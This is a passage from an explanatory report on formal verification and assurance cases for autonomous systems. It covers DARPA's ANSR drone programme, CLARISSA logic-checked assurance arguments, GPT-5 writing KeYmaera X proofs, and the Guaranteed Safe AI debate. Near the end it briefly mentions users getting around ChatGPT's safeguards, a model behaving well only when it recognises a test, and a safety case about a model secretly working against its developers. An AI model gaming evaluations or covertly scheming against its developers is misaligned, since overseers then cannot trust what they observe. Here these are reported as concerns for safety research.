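|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 5 m | 29 m | 77.5% |
| 12 m/s | 10 m | 34 m | 65% |
| 8 m/s | 10 m | 22 m | 95% |

The stricter margin shrinks the assured region, and a lower speed enlarges it but slows the search. DARPA wanted methods for analysing this trade-off and for adjusting the specification or the system to enlarge the region. Tests would have to bound the risk under the conditions that the proof leaves out, as in ScenicProver's analysis of a drone.

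The boundary of the assured region is harder to find than in this example when a system depends on a neural network, because no formula gives the conditions in which the network detects every obstacle. The drone must also be able to determine in flight whether it is still inside that region.

### The surveillance mission and its targets

ANSR's test mission was for a drone to monitor a crowded city without human help. A soldier marks an area, and the drone decides where to fly, identifies people and vehicles, and builds a shared map showing which are friendly, hostile or neutral. In DARPA's plan, the drone also carries an "effects payload", a military term that can include weapons, and a human supervises the payload's use.

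The first phase was to last 18 months and test parts of the task separately in simulation. For instance, a team working on flight could assume perfect perception. The next two phases were to last 15 months each. The second was to combine the parts into complete simulated missions, and the third was to end with a live exercise at a military site.

DARPA set a target of a tenfold improvement over existing systems. It put current accuracy at 60% for object recognition with a moderate amount of training data, and at 30–40% or less for activity recognition. For object recognition, a tenfold improvement could mean cutting the error rate from 40% to 4%, since accuracy can't rise tenfold from 60%.

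The robustness goal was to lose less than 5% of performance when an opponent changes the scene, for example by altering how vehicles move or replacing one type of vehicle with another. If the 5% is relative, a drone that finds 80% of its targets in ordinary scenes must still find more than 76% in altered ones. A drone that finds only 20% in both would also meet this goal, so it means little without the accuracy goal.

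A separate team was to look for changes that make the system fail and to test the assurance claims. A failure inside the assured region would expose a gap in the model or an error in the proof. A failure outside it wouldn't contradict the proof, but could show that the estimate of the remaining risk was too low.

### Who took part

DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists eight organisations that were to develop algorithms. Four of them, SRI International, Vanderbilt University, Collins Aerospace and the University of California, Berkeley, were also to develop the assurance methods. Systems & Technology Research was responsible for the test cases, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory for the evaluation. The independent evaluation matters because every organisation working on assurance was also building systems of the kind it had to assess.

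Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* gives ANSR's budget as $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026, a total of $46.6 million. It attributes the drop in 2026 to an accounting change and probably to the programme nearing its end.

### The simulated missions

The test environment, HAMERITT, simulates drone searches in a suburban neighbourhood. Keno, Pioch and colleagues (2024) report in *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* more than 9,000 scenario variations for the first evaluation, with different routes, flight heights, weather and camera noise. Each scenario comes with symbolic information, including areas to search, the probability that the target is in each part of each area, and zones the drone must not enter.

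Some of these zones apply only at certain times. If a street is closed to the drone from time t₁ to t₂, the safety claim is

□(t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂ → the drone is not over the street)

HAMERITT can close a street just as the target car drives along it, so that the drone has to find the car from elsewhere. A mission-success claim here is that the drone will find the car within the time limit.

The scenarios also describe relations between objects, such as a garage to the right of the target car. At least one definition, that of "in front of", appears to be wrong. Angles run anticlockwise from the car's heading, so "right of" is correctly defined as 270 degrees, but "in front of" is defined as 180 degrees, which is behind the car. A reasoning tool that follows this definition would look behind the car for an object in front of it.

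*NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) tests a complete search system from the ANSR team at Monash University in this environment. The drone had five minutes to find cars from descriptions such as "red SUV". A language model writes short programs that call vision networks to detect and classify cars. A world model combines repeated detections and discards impossible ones, such as cars inside walls. A planner called SNaC decides which areas to search and for how long.

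The comparison system used the detector YOLO-World and the planner Fields2Cover, both originally selected for the ANSR programme. A car counted as found if its reported position was within 5 metres of its true position. The F1 score in the table combines the share of reported cars that were correct with the share of target cars that the system reported.

| Planner | Perception | World model | Success rate | F1 score of the final report |
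|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields2Cover | YOLO-World | no | 29.6% | 4.4% |
| SNaC | YOLO-World | no | 31.7% | 6.2% |
| Fields2Cover | NEUSIS | no | 36.2% | 24.4% |
| Fields2Cover | NEUSIS | yes | 36.3% | 30.6% |
| SNaC | NEUSIS | no | 40.3% | 41.3% |
| SNaC | NEUSIS | yes | 61.8% | 52.1% |

The world model raised the success rate by about 22 percentage points with SNaC but hardly at all with Fields2Cover. This is probably because SNaC uses the world model's updated probabilities to decide where to search next.

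Whether NEUSIS met the target of a tenfold improvement depends on the measure. The F1 score of its final reports was almost twelve times that of the comparison system, but its success rate only doubled, and the share of cars it missed fell from 70% to 38%. About 40% of the cars in its final reports were still wrong. These are early results from simulation.

The comparison measures mission success but doesn't count entries into forbidden zones. SNaC plans paths around obstacles and these zones, but it starts with a correct map of the walls and trees, whereas ProMis allows for map errors. The results therefore don't establish a safety claim or an assured region.

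### Results from the assurance teams

The assurance teams have published more about their plans than about results for the surveillance mission. Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)* describes a planned framework for building assurance arguments with probabilities and updating the estimated risk during operation. It also acknowledges that the expected advantages of neuro-symbolic systems "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples".

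SRI received $5.4 million to develop TrinityNS, a framework that combines large pretrained networks with logic programming, according to SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)*. Cong Liu led a team at Collins Aerospace that studied a neuro-symbolic way to fine-tune language models, according to Florida Tech's page *Dr. Cong Liu*. Berkeley's scene language Scenic, which ScenicProver also uses, was meant to generate more varied scenarios for HAMERITT.

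As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public account of the live exercise, no published scores against the accuracy or robustness targets, and no published assured region for the whole surveillance mission. The exercise may not have taken place yet. DARPA told applicants to budget for a start in January 2023, and the three phases total 48 months, so the programme would end in January 2027.

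### CLARA

DARPA has since started a related programme, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA). Grosof (2026), the programme manager, describes it as exploratory work on new foundations for combining learning and reasoning with high assurance. Proposals were due by 10 April 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. One group of teams will develop the theory and algorithms, including guarantees about what tools can verify and how much computation they need. A second group will build a software library for combining the results.

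CLARA covers neural networks and other kinds of machine learning, as well as logic programs, the family to which ProMis's rules belong. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) defines the assurance the programme requires as verifiability together with strong explainability to humans, based on automated proofs and logical building blocks that experts have checked. One applicant asked whether such proofs would be enough to demonstrate explainability, or whether teams should plan studies with human participants. DARPA replied only that it does not expect teams other than the independent evaluators to need ethics approval for such studies.

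## Checking the assurance argument itself by machine

A decision to deploy a drone depends on proofs, test reports, sensor specifications and a judgement that no hazard has been overlooked. Engineers combine these in an assurance case, which they usually write in prose for people to review. CLARISSA, a project DARPA funded to speed up software certification, translates the case into a logic program so a machine can check whether the conclusion follows. Honeywell, the safety firm Adelard, SRI International and the University of Texas at Dallas built it.

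### Claims, steps and doubts

CLARISSA uses a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The argument is a tree with the top claim at the root and evidence at the leaves. Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *CLARISSA*, allow only five kinds of step between them:

| Step | What it does | Example for a car that must stop before an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
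| Concretion | makes a vague claim precise | "the car is safe" becomes "the car never hits the obstacle" |
| Substitution | carries a claim over to another object or property | the control rule is safe in the model, so it is safe in the car |
| Decomposition | splits a claim into parts | the control rule is safe and the brakes work |
| Calculation | computes one value from others | the stopping distance follows from speed and braking rate |
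| Evidence incorporation | connects a claim to evidence | track tests measured a braking rate of at least B |

A step can also have a side claim, which states what must be true for the step to be justified. For a decomposition, the side claim is usually that the parts cover everything. The sub-claims and side claim together must entail the parent claim, not just make it likely.

Evidence needs more care, because tests rarely measure the exact property the argument depends on. One way to judge evidence is Good's measure, log(P(E|C)/P(E|¬C)), which compares the probability of the evidence E when the claim C is true with its probability when C is false. Suppose good brakes pass a track test 99% of the time. If weak brakes pass it 90% of the time, the ratio is only 1.1, so a pass is weak evidence that the brakes are good. The ratio rises to 99 if weak brakes pass only 1% of the time.

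An argument is finished when no credible doubt remains that could change the verdict. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to record such doubts as "defeaters", which can apply to any claim, step or piece of evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim false, from undercutting ones, which are reasons to doubt it. For the claim that the brakes work, a failed brake test is a rebutting defeater and a miscalibrated test rig is an undercutting one.

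Developers investigate each defeater with an argument of its own. If it is true, they must change the case or the system. If it is false, it stays in the file as a comment for later readers with the same worry. Developers can also accept a defeater as a residual risk if they explain why the risk is tolerable.

### Five clauses and one defeater

In a logic program, ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". A small argument for the braking car has five clauses:

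```
no_collision :- rule_safe, brakes_ok, list_complete.
brakes_ok :- track_tests.
rule_safe.
track_tests.
list_complete.
```

The last three clauses are facts. The first stands for a proof about the control rule, the second for a test report, and the third for the side claim that nothing else needs considering. To answer the query "no_collision", the program tries to derive each term on the right of the first clause. Two are facts and "brakes_ok" follows from "track_tests", so the query succeeds.

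Now a reviewer notices that all the tests took place on dry asphalt, and attaches a defeater to the second step: the brakes may deliver less than B on a wet road. In Bloomfield and colleagues' translation, the step then also requires the defeater to be false:

```
brakes_ok :- track_tests, -weak_when_wet.
```

The minus sign is strict negation, so the program has to derive positively that the brakes are not weak in the wet. Nothing in the program allows this, so "brakes_ok" and "no_collision" can no longer be derived.

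| What people have done about the defeater | Added to the program | Is no_collision derivable? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | nothing | no |
| Tested in the wet and found the brakes weak | `weak_when_wet.` | no |
| Tested in the wet and measured at least B | `-weak_when_wet :- wet_tests.` and `wet_tests.` | yes |
| Accepted the risk because the car rarely drives in rain | `-weak_when_wet.` | yes |

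In the first two rows the top claim is unsupported, but that doesn't make it false. A car with weak brakes may still never hit anything, so inferring a collision from the failed sub-claim would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. In the last two rows the program returns the same result for a risk that has been ruled out and a risk that has been accepted, so a person has to read the written justification to tell them apart.

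Varadarajan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had extended the tools to handle refuted defeaters at several levels, but Bloomfield and colleagues said a year later that the implementation did not yet support reasoning with refutations.

CLARISSA also calculates confidence, separately from the logic. It adds up the doubts about the sub-claims, as ScenicProver adds up the risks of its components, but the numbers are people's degrees of belief and need not be based on tests.

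### What the checks found

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) reports the main published trial, which applied the method to ArduCopter, open-source autopilot software, for a drone that carries out surveillance within a fixed area. The top claim, that the software is fit for purpose in its intended environment, rested on three properties: the specified behaviour is what users need, the software implements it correctly, and the software does nothing else that is unacceptable.

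Prose is hard to translate into logic, so users also enter each claim as an object, a property and an environment, such as "ArduCopter software", "fit for purpose" and "intended environment". The tool exports these as clauses for s(CASP), a logic-programming system with a second kind of negation, in which "not p" succeeds when p can't be derived. So if the query for the top claim fails, the user can query its negation and get an explanation. In the braking example, the explanation would lead from "no_collision" to "brakes_ok" and then to the open question about wet roads.

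Other queries look for different faults:

- **Contradictions.** A rule can state that nothing may both have no vulnerabilities and have residual security risks. The program then searches for any object with both properties.
- **Unmet conditions.** A claim that testing met the aviation software standard DO-178C required three others: the tests cover the requirements, the tests passed, and they exercise enough of the code's structure.
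- **Gaps.** Every assessment of ArduCopter had to be marked as complete. The query returned the security assessment, which was not.

The team also shows how the program reports a missing property. In their example, the missing property is that the software does nothing unacceptable. Most of the defeaters people recorded for ArduCopter concerned weak justifications and claims that needed more evidence.

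These are mostly bookkeeping errors, which matter when a case is too large for one reviewer to keep in mind. The program can detect that two properties conflict only if someone has written a rule defining that conflict. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from authors and evaluators on further cases in avionics and nuclear power, but they give no counts of faults found or reviewing time saved. This makes it hard to judge how much the checks add to a careful reading.

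### Keeping the argument up to date

A software update may make a complete assurance argument wrong. In *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues simulated a code update that added log4j, a software library with a known security hole. The update caused the analysis tools to run again, and one security property failed. CLARISSA then generated a defeater and attached it to the claim that relied on that property.

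*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) connects an assurance case to model checking. Its example is a wheeled robot that visits four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation at each. The robot's safety controller has three modes. In Patrol, the robot drives at full speed. A warning-level reading triggers Caution, in which the robot slows down, and a critical reading triggers Emergency Retrieval, in which it stops and waits for someone to collect it.

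The team modelled the robot twice, first as state machines in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots. They used the model checker FDR4 to search all runs of these state machines and found that the 209-state safety controller never gets stuck and always responds in the same way to the same events. Further requirements cover the order of the waypoints, the speed after each reading, and the blocking of operator commands outside Patrol.

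The second model is a Markov chain for PRISM, the probabilistic model checker also used for the taxiing aircraft. Each of the four moves has a 1% chance of taking the robot into a forbidden zone. Each new reading is critical with probability 2% and at warning level with probability 8%. If a critical reading always stopped the robot, it would complete its route with probability

0.99⁴ × 0.98³ = 90.4%

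The second exponent is 3 because the last reading comes when the mission has already succeeded.

However, the published model gives 93.2%. The robot's next move and the controller's switch to Emergency Retrieval are separate steps, and when both are possible, PRISM picks one at random with equal probability. The robot therefore drives on after a critical reading half the time. The RoboChart requirements instead tie each reading to the matching speed command. An assurance case that cites both models therefore relies on evidence about two robots that respond differently to a critical reading.

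Whenever someone saves the file of properties, a plugin called PRISM2GSN runs PRISM, extracts the results and writes a new assurance argument in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal is that the properties hold, and each property becomes a sub-goal with its formula and result attached. This removes copying errors, but several of the results are only numbers, so someone still has to decide whether, for example, a 93.2% chance of completing the route is enough.

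The formulas need checking too. One of them is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution:

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

The formula actually means that, with probability 1, a mission will at some point encounter warning-level radiation while the robot is in Caution. Most missions never encounter warning-level radiation, so the formula is false however well the controller works. Expressing the intended claim requires an implication inside an "always" operator.

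Much of the pipeline is still a plan. People manually link the RoboChart results and add the tags meant to connect goals to monitors. In the full design, a goal would reopen when a monitor detects a broken assumption or confidence falls below a threshold such as 0.95. Engineers would then redo the evidence in order of cost and importance. The robot has no learned component, and Abeywickrama and colleagues leave such components to future work.

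### Premises that no program can check

The five clauses for the braking car omit how the car measures its distance to the obstacle, and the program can't detect this flaw. If the car relies on a camera and a neural network, a large error in the estimated distance can cause a crash even with perfect brakes and a proved control rule. The program still derives "no_collision" because "list_complete" is given as a fact.

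Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish validity from soundness. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, which a machine can check. It is sound if its premises are also true, which people have to assess by judging each justification. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect".

The problem is worse for learned components. Traditional safety cases assume that engineers have analysed all the hazards of a system built to a specification. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that this assumption fails for AI systems whose capabilities developers discover only after training.

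Bloomfield and colleagues let a reviewer who has a doubt about the camera attach a defeater to "list_complete" without any evidence. The top claim then cannot be derived until someone deals with the defeater. They also want developers to deliberately raise doubts about their own case, to guard against confirmation bias.

CLARISSA also stores common arguments as templates, called theories, along with their known defeaters. Anyone who uses a template has to refute each defeater or accept the risk. A template for lidar could include the defeater that shiny surfaces may return no reading, which caused the racing car with a verified network to crash in all ten runs. But the templates don't help the first team to meet a problem, and Bloomfield and colleagues leave systematic ways to search for new defeaters to a separate report.

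Defeaters can also make a weak case look strong. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of these "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording why each one was included and why any were dismissed. A logic program can't distinguish trivial doubts from serious ones, because both have the same form.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to examine Google DeepMind's argument that one of its language models could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. One premise was that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 without any concealment. They found it by looking at past accidents, and no check of the argument's form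 would have led them to it. The whole review took about four person-months.

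## Language models that write the proofs and the models

Formal guarantees take a lot of work, mainly because experts write the models and proofs by hand. An AI coding agent wrote the proofs for the ScenicProver drone in a few minutes, but they were about software that works in discrete steps. Proofs about continuous motion are harder for a language model, partly because it has few examples to learn from. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could write such proofs for KeYmaera X.

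### Proposing and checking proofs

The tasks are hybrid games, in which a controller must succeed whatever its environment does. GPT-5 first works out which player makes each choice. The system then repeats three steps:

1. GPT-5 proposes a tactic, which a human expert would otherwise write.
2. KeYmaera X runs the tactic. If this completes the proof, the search ends.
3. If not, KeYmaera X reports where the proof failed. GPT-5 summarises what it has learned and what to try next, and the next proposal starts from this summary.

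As with tactics written by people, a mistaken one can only fail. The external program Z3 decides the arithmetic.

In one task, a forest department must keep the numbers of prey, x, and predators, y, above given minimums forever. The populations follow the equations

x′ = ax − bxy, y′ = dxy − gy

The department can add animals only when it has funding, and the gaps between funding rounds can be any length. The solution is to bring the populations to x = g/d prey and y = a/b predators, where both rates of change are zero. With a = 0.5, b = 0.05, d = 0.01 and g = 0.4, that means 40 prey and 10 predators. A forest with 30 prey and 8 predators needs 10 more prey and 2 more predators, and the numbers then stay constant until the next funding round.

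GPT-5 turned this idea into a 49-line tactic. It had to find an invariant for the repeated funding rounds and give formulas for the number of animals to add. The usual proof rule for differential invariants doesn't apply directly, so it had to choose a rarely used one. It also worked around a bug in KeYmaera X that blocked a valid step. The proof covers unlimited time, whereas a 2025 competition problem with the same kind of equations covered only 3.64 time units.

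However, the proof assumes exact counts. If the department's count is off by one animal, the populations in the model cycle around the equilibrium instead of staying there, and they could fall below a minimum that is close to the equilibrium.

The team made two attempts at each proof, each with four parallel runs and a budget of $12. The table gives the cost of the GPT-5 calls, including those for a second experiment in which the system had to find a control rule.

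| Task | Proof, first attempt | Proof, second attempt | Control rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | none for $12.00 | $3.60 | $2.80 |
| Train with air brakes | $7.00 | $5.20 | $5.50 |
| Chemical reaction | $2.00 | $3.70 | $0.70 |
| Nuclear plant coolant | $6.90 | $5.80 | none for $10.00 |
| Coupled oscillators | $3.30 | $5.50 | $0.70 |

The successful attempts took between 17 and 47 minutes. A human expert had needed three days for the coolant proof. KeYmaera X's own automation proved none of the five theorems. When GPT-5 received the full list of earlier attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two.

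The system works backwards from the goal to find a control rule. For each part of the program, it looks for a condition under which the controller can still win. It computes the easy conditions itself, and GPT-5 guesses the others, such as loop invariants. Z3 or KeYmaera X checks each guess. If a check fails, GPT-5 tries a harder proof or returns to an earlier guess that may have caused the problem. In the forest task, the system found that neither population may start above its balance value, since the department can't remove animals.

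The full system found four of the five control rules. Without the harder proofs and guided backtracking, it found two. The group's earlier synthesis tool found none, though it might have succeeded with heuristics written for each task. Five tasks chosen by the developers are too few to predict success on industrial systems, and none contains a learned component.

AI provers have improved considerably since GPT-5. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with code for the proof assistant Lean. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that a proof of the hypothesis developed with Claude runs to 17 million lines of Lean and has passed independent checks. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how any mathematician with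 a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own results. Progress on hybrid systems may be slower because KeYmaera X has a much smaller library of existing proofs than Lean, but proofs will probably keep getting easier to produce.

### From English to a formal model

Before anyone can prove something about a system, someone must describe the system in logic. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, gave language models 20 undergraduate physics problems and asked them to write the motion as hybrid games. In one problem, a point covers half a distance at speed v₀. It then travels at v₁ for half the remaining time and at v₂ for the other half. Its average speed is

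2v₀(v₁ + v₂) / (2v₀ + v₁ + v₂)

With speeds of 10, 20 and 40 metres per second, the average is 15.

KeYmaera X's parser checked the syntax, and the language model had up to three chances to fix any errors. To test the meaning, a program worked out when the player could win the game and compared those conditions with the textbook solution. In this problem, the player should win exactly when the proposed average speed is correct. The program also checked that enough variables changed, because a language model could otherwise pass by writing down the answer without modelling any motion.

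Kabra and colleagues describe a subtle error in a model of this problem. The model defined half the distance as wherever the point was when the first stage ended. The player could therefore run every stage for zero seconds, so the point never moved and any average speed counted as correct. The remedy is to set the distance beforehand and test whether the point has covered half of it. Even then, the formula matched the textbook solution only after the team added assumptions the textbook does not state, such as that the distance is not zero.

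With worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's o3 solved 70% of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 45% and GPT-4o solved 20%. No model solved the remaining six problems. Two of these required finding an optimum, such as the launch angle at which a boat drifts least, two had non-polynomial equations, and two involved other complicated motion. The best formulas for these problems may have been correct, but the checking program couldn't handle them.

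The 70% figure counts a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed. Picking out the correct attempt required the textbook answer, which an engineer modelling a new vehicle doesn't have. Kabra and colleagues point out that engineers can instead compare a model's predictions with measurements from test runs. This can reveal mismatches like the one between the highway simulator's "brake" action and its specification, but only in situations the tests cover.

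### True theorems about the wrong system

A prover rejects a wrong proof whether a person or a language model wrote it, unless the prover has a fault, such as the soundness bug in Lean that Xena mentions. But it will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. In an example from *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o translated a requirement into LTL by joining three conditions with "and", and left out the "implies" that the requirement needed. The result was a "silent failure", a formula with valid syntax but the wrong meaning.

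The same mistake is easy to see in the rule "if the light is red, the car brakes," which is written □(red → brake). Replacing the implication with "and" gives □(red ∧ brake), which requires the light to be red and the car to be braking at all times. If an engineer tries to prove this formula, the first green light violates it, and someone will probably notice. The mistake is more dangerous in an assumption. An engineer who assumed □(red ∧ brake) could correctly prove that the car never hits crossing traffic, but the theorem would apply only to a car that brakes all the time.

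In tests on 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems, language models were good at picking out the basic conditions but poor at combining them. In a more recent study, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), language models translated 11 of 15 requirements perfectly or nearly so, but the study still recommends that people check complex requirements that contain implications. Existing tools give reviewers little help with these checks. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) finds that the tools concentrate on whether a formula is well formed, not on whether it matches the original intent.

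A correctly written claim can also be too weak. In the oscillator task, the controller chooses the starting positions and speeds so that the sum of the two positions never exceeds a positive limit. Setting all of these values to zero meets this requirement, because the oscillators then never move. For the control-rule experiment, the team therefore asked in English for the oscillators to swing in opposite directions, but the prover checks only the formula. When the team removed GPT-5's initial planning step, one of the three control rules that passed the checks was not the one they had asked for.

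In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) suggests specifying both the behaviours a system is allowed to produce and those it must be able to produce. The second set rules out a system that is safe only because it can do nothing, but it doesn't ensure that a system completes its task.

### Guarantees for systems with foundation models

Specifications become harder to write when the system contains a foundation model, a large general-purpose network such as a language model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose guarantees even for very capable AI systems. Their approach has three parts:

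- A **world model** describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

For the braking car, these would be the equations of motion, the condition p ≤ S and KeYmaera X. The AI system can remain a black box if the verifier checks each output before it takes effect, much as a shield checks a network's driving decisions.

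Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the present situation with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

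Zheng and colleagues have a narrower aim in their October 2026 agenda for vehicles and robots. They advise verifying the parts around a foundation model, such as the interface that outputs its recognition results, rather than trying to prove the model itself correct. A vision model that outputs "pedestrian" should also give its uncertainty and the conditions under which the result is reliable, and it should return "unknown" when those conditions fail. If a new version of the model satisfies the same contracts, engineers may not have to verify the whole system again.

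In this agenda, foundation models also propose specifications, proofs and code, which independent tools then check, as in the GPT-5 experiment. The difficult step is turning images into symbols. A vision model's output can have the correct format but give the wrong position for a pedestrian, which makes all later reasoning wrong. Zheng and colleagues list this as an open problem, and their agenda has no experiments of its own.

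### Can anyone write the world model?

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI object that no one can write an adequate world model or specification for the most serious dangers. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves acknowledge that "harmful" advice from a chatbot is hard to define, since the harm depends on many facts about the world. Critics add that a proof about a machine's design doesn't establish that a particular machine was built to that design.

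Some objections are to a stronger claim than the proposal makes. Martinez Suñe points out that the proposal doesn't rely on a failure rate of 0%. If a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But this bound falls quickly as n grows. If ε is one in a million and the system takes ten steps per second, the bound is 96.5% after an hour and 42% after a day.

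Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible if an AI system can reliably carry out a dangerous plan. A guarantee needs somewhat more than such a plan does, because it has to cover every course the system might take, while the plan needs accurate predictions for only one course of events.

A better reply is that a world model can be accurate without being precise. Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* explains that the model has to include everything that could really happen, but may include more. The highway model does this by letting the other car brake at any time. Ammann applies the idea to the objection that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells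 and find no pair that lets the virus into a cell. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only infection, so a gene that made a known bacterium resistant to antibiotics could pass.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, suggests a specification that is much easier to formalise in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine can't make anything else. Safety would then depend on the board's judgement.

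Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as part of a broader portfolio but thinks many papers claim too much for it. In response to Ammann, he objects that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but argue for the work's importance by calling for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI. He also thinks that Ammann's plan to use monitors during operation is inconsistent with already having a guarantee.

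The objection about monitors is weak, because guarantees for physical systems depend on assumptions that a monitor can check. ModelPlex, for example, checks whether a car moves as its equations describe. The objection about scope is stronger. Ammann, who recommends the approach for problems such as managing electrical grids and supply chains, accepts that it doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. A robot that takes spoken instructions and works among people faces both difficulties, so a guarantee could cover its movements but not everything it might say or persuade someone to do.
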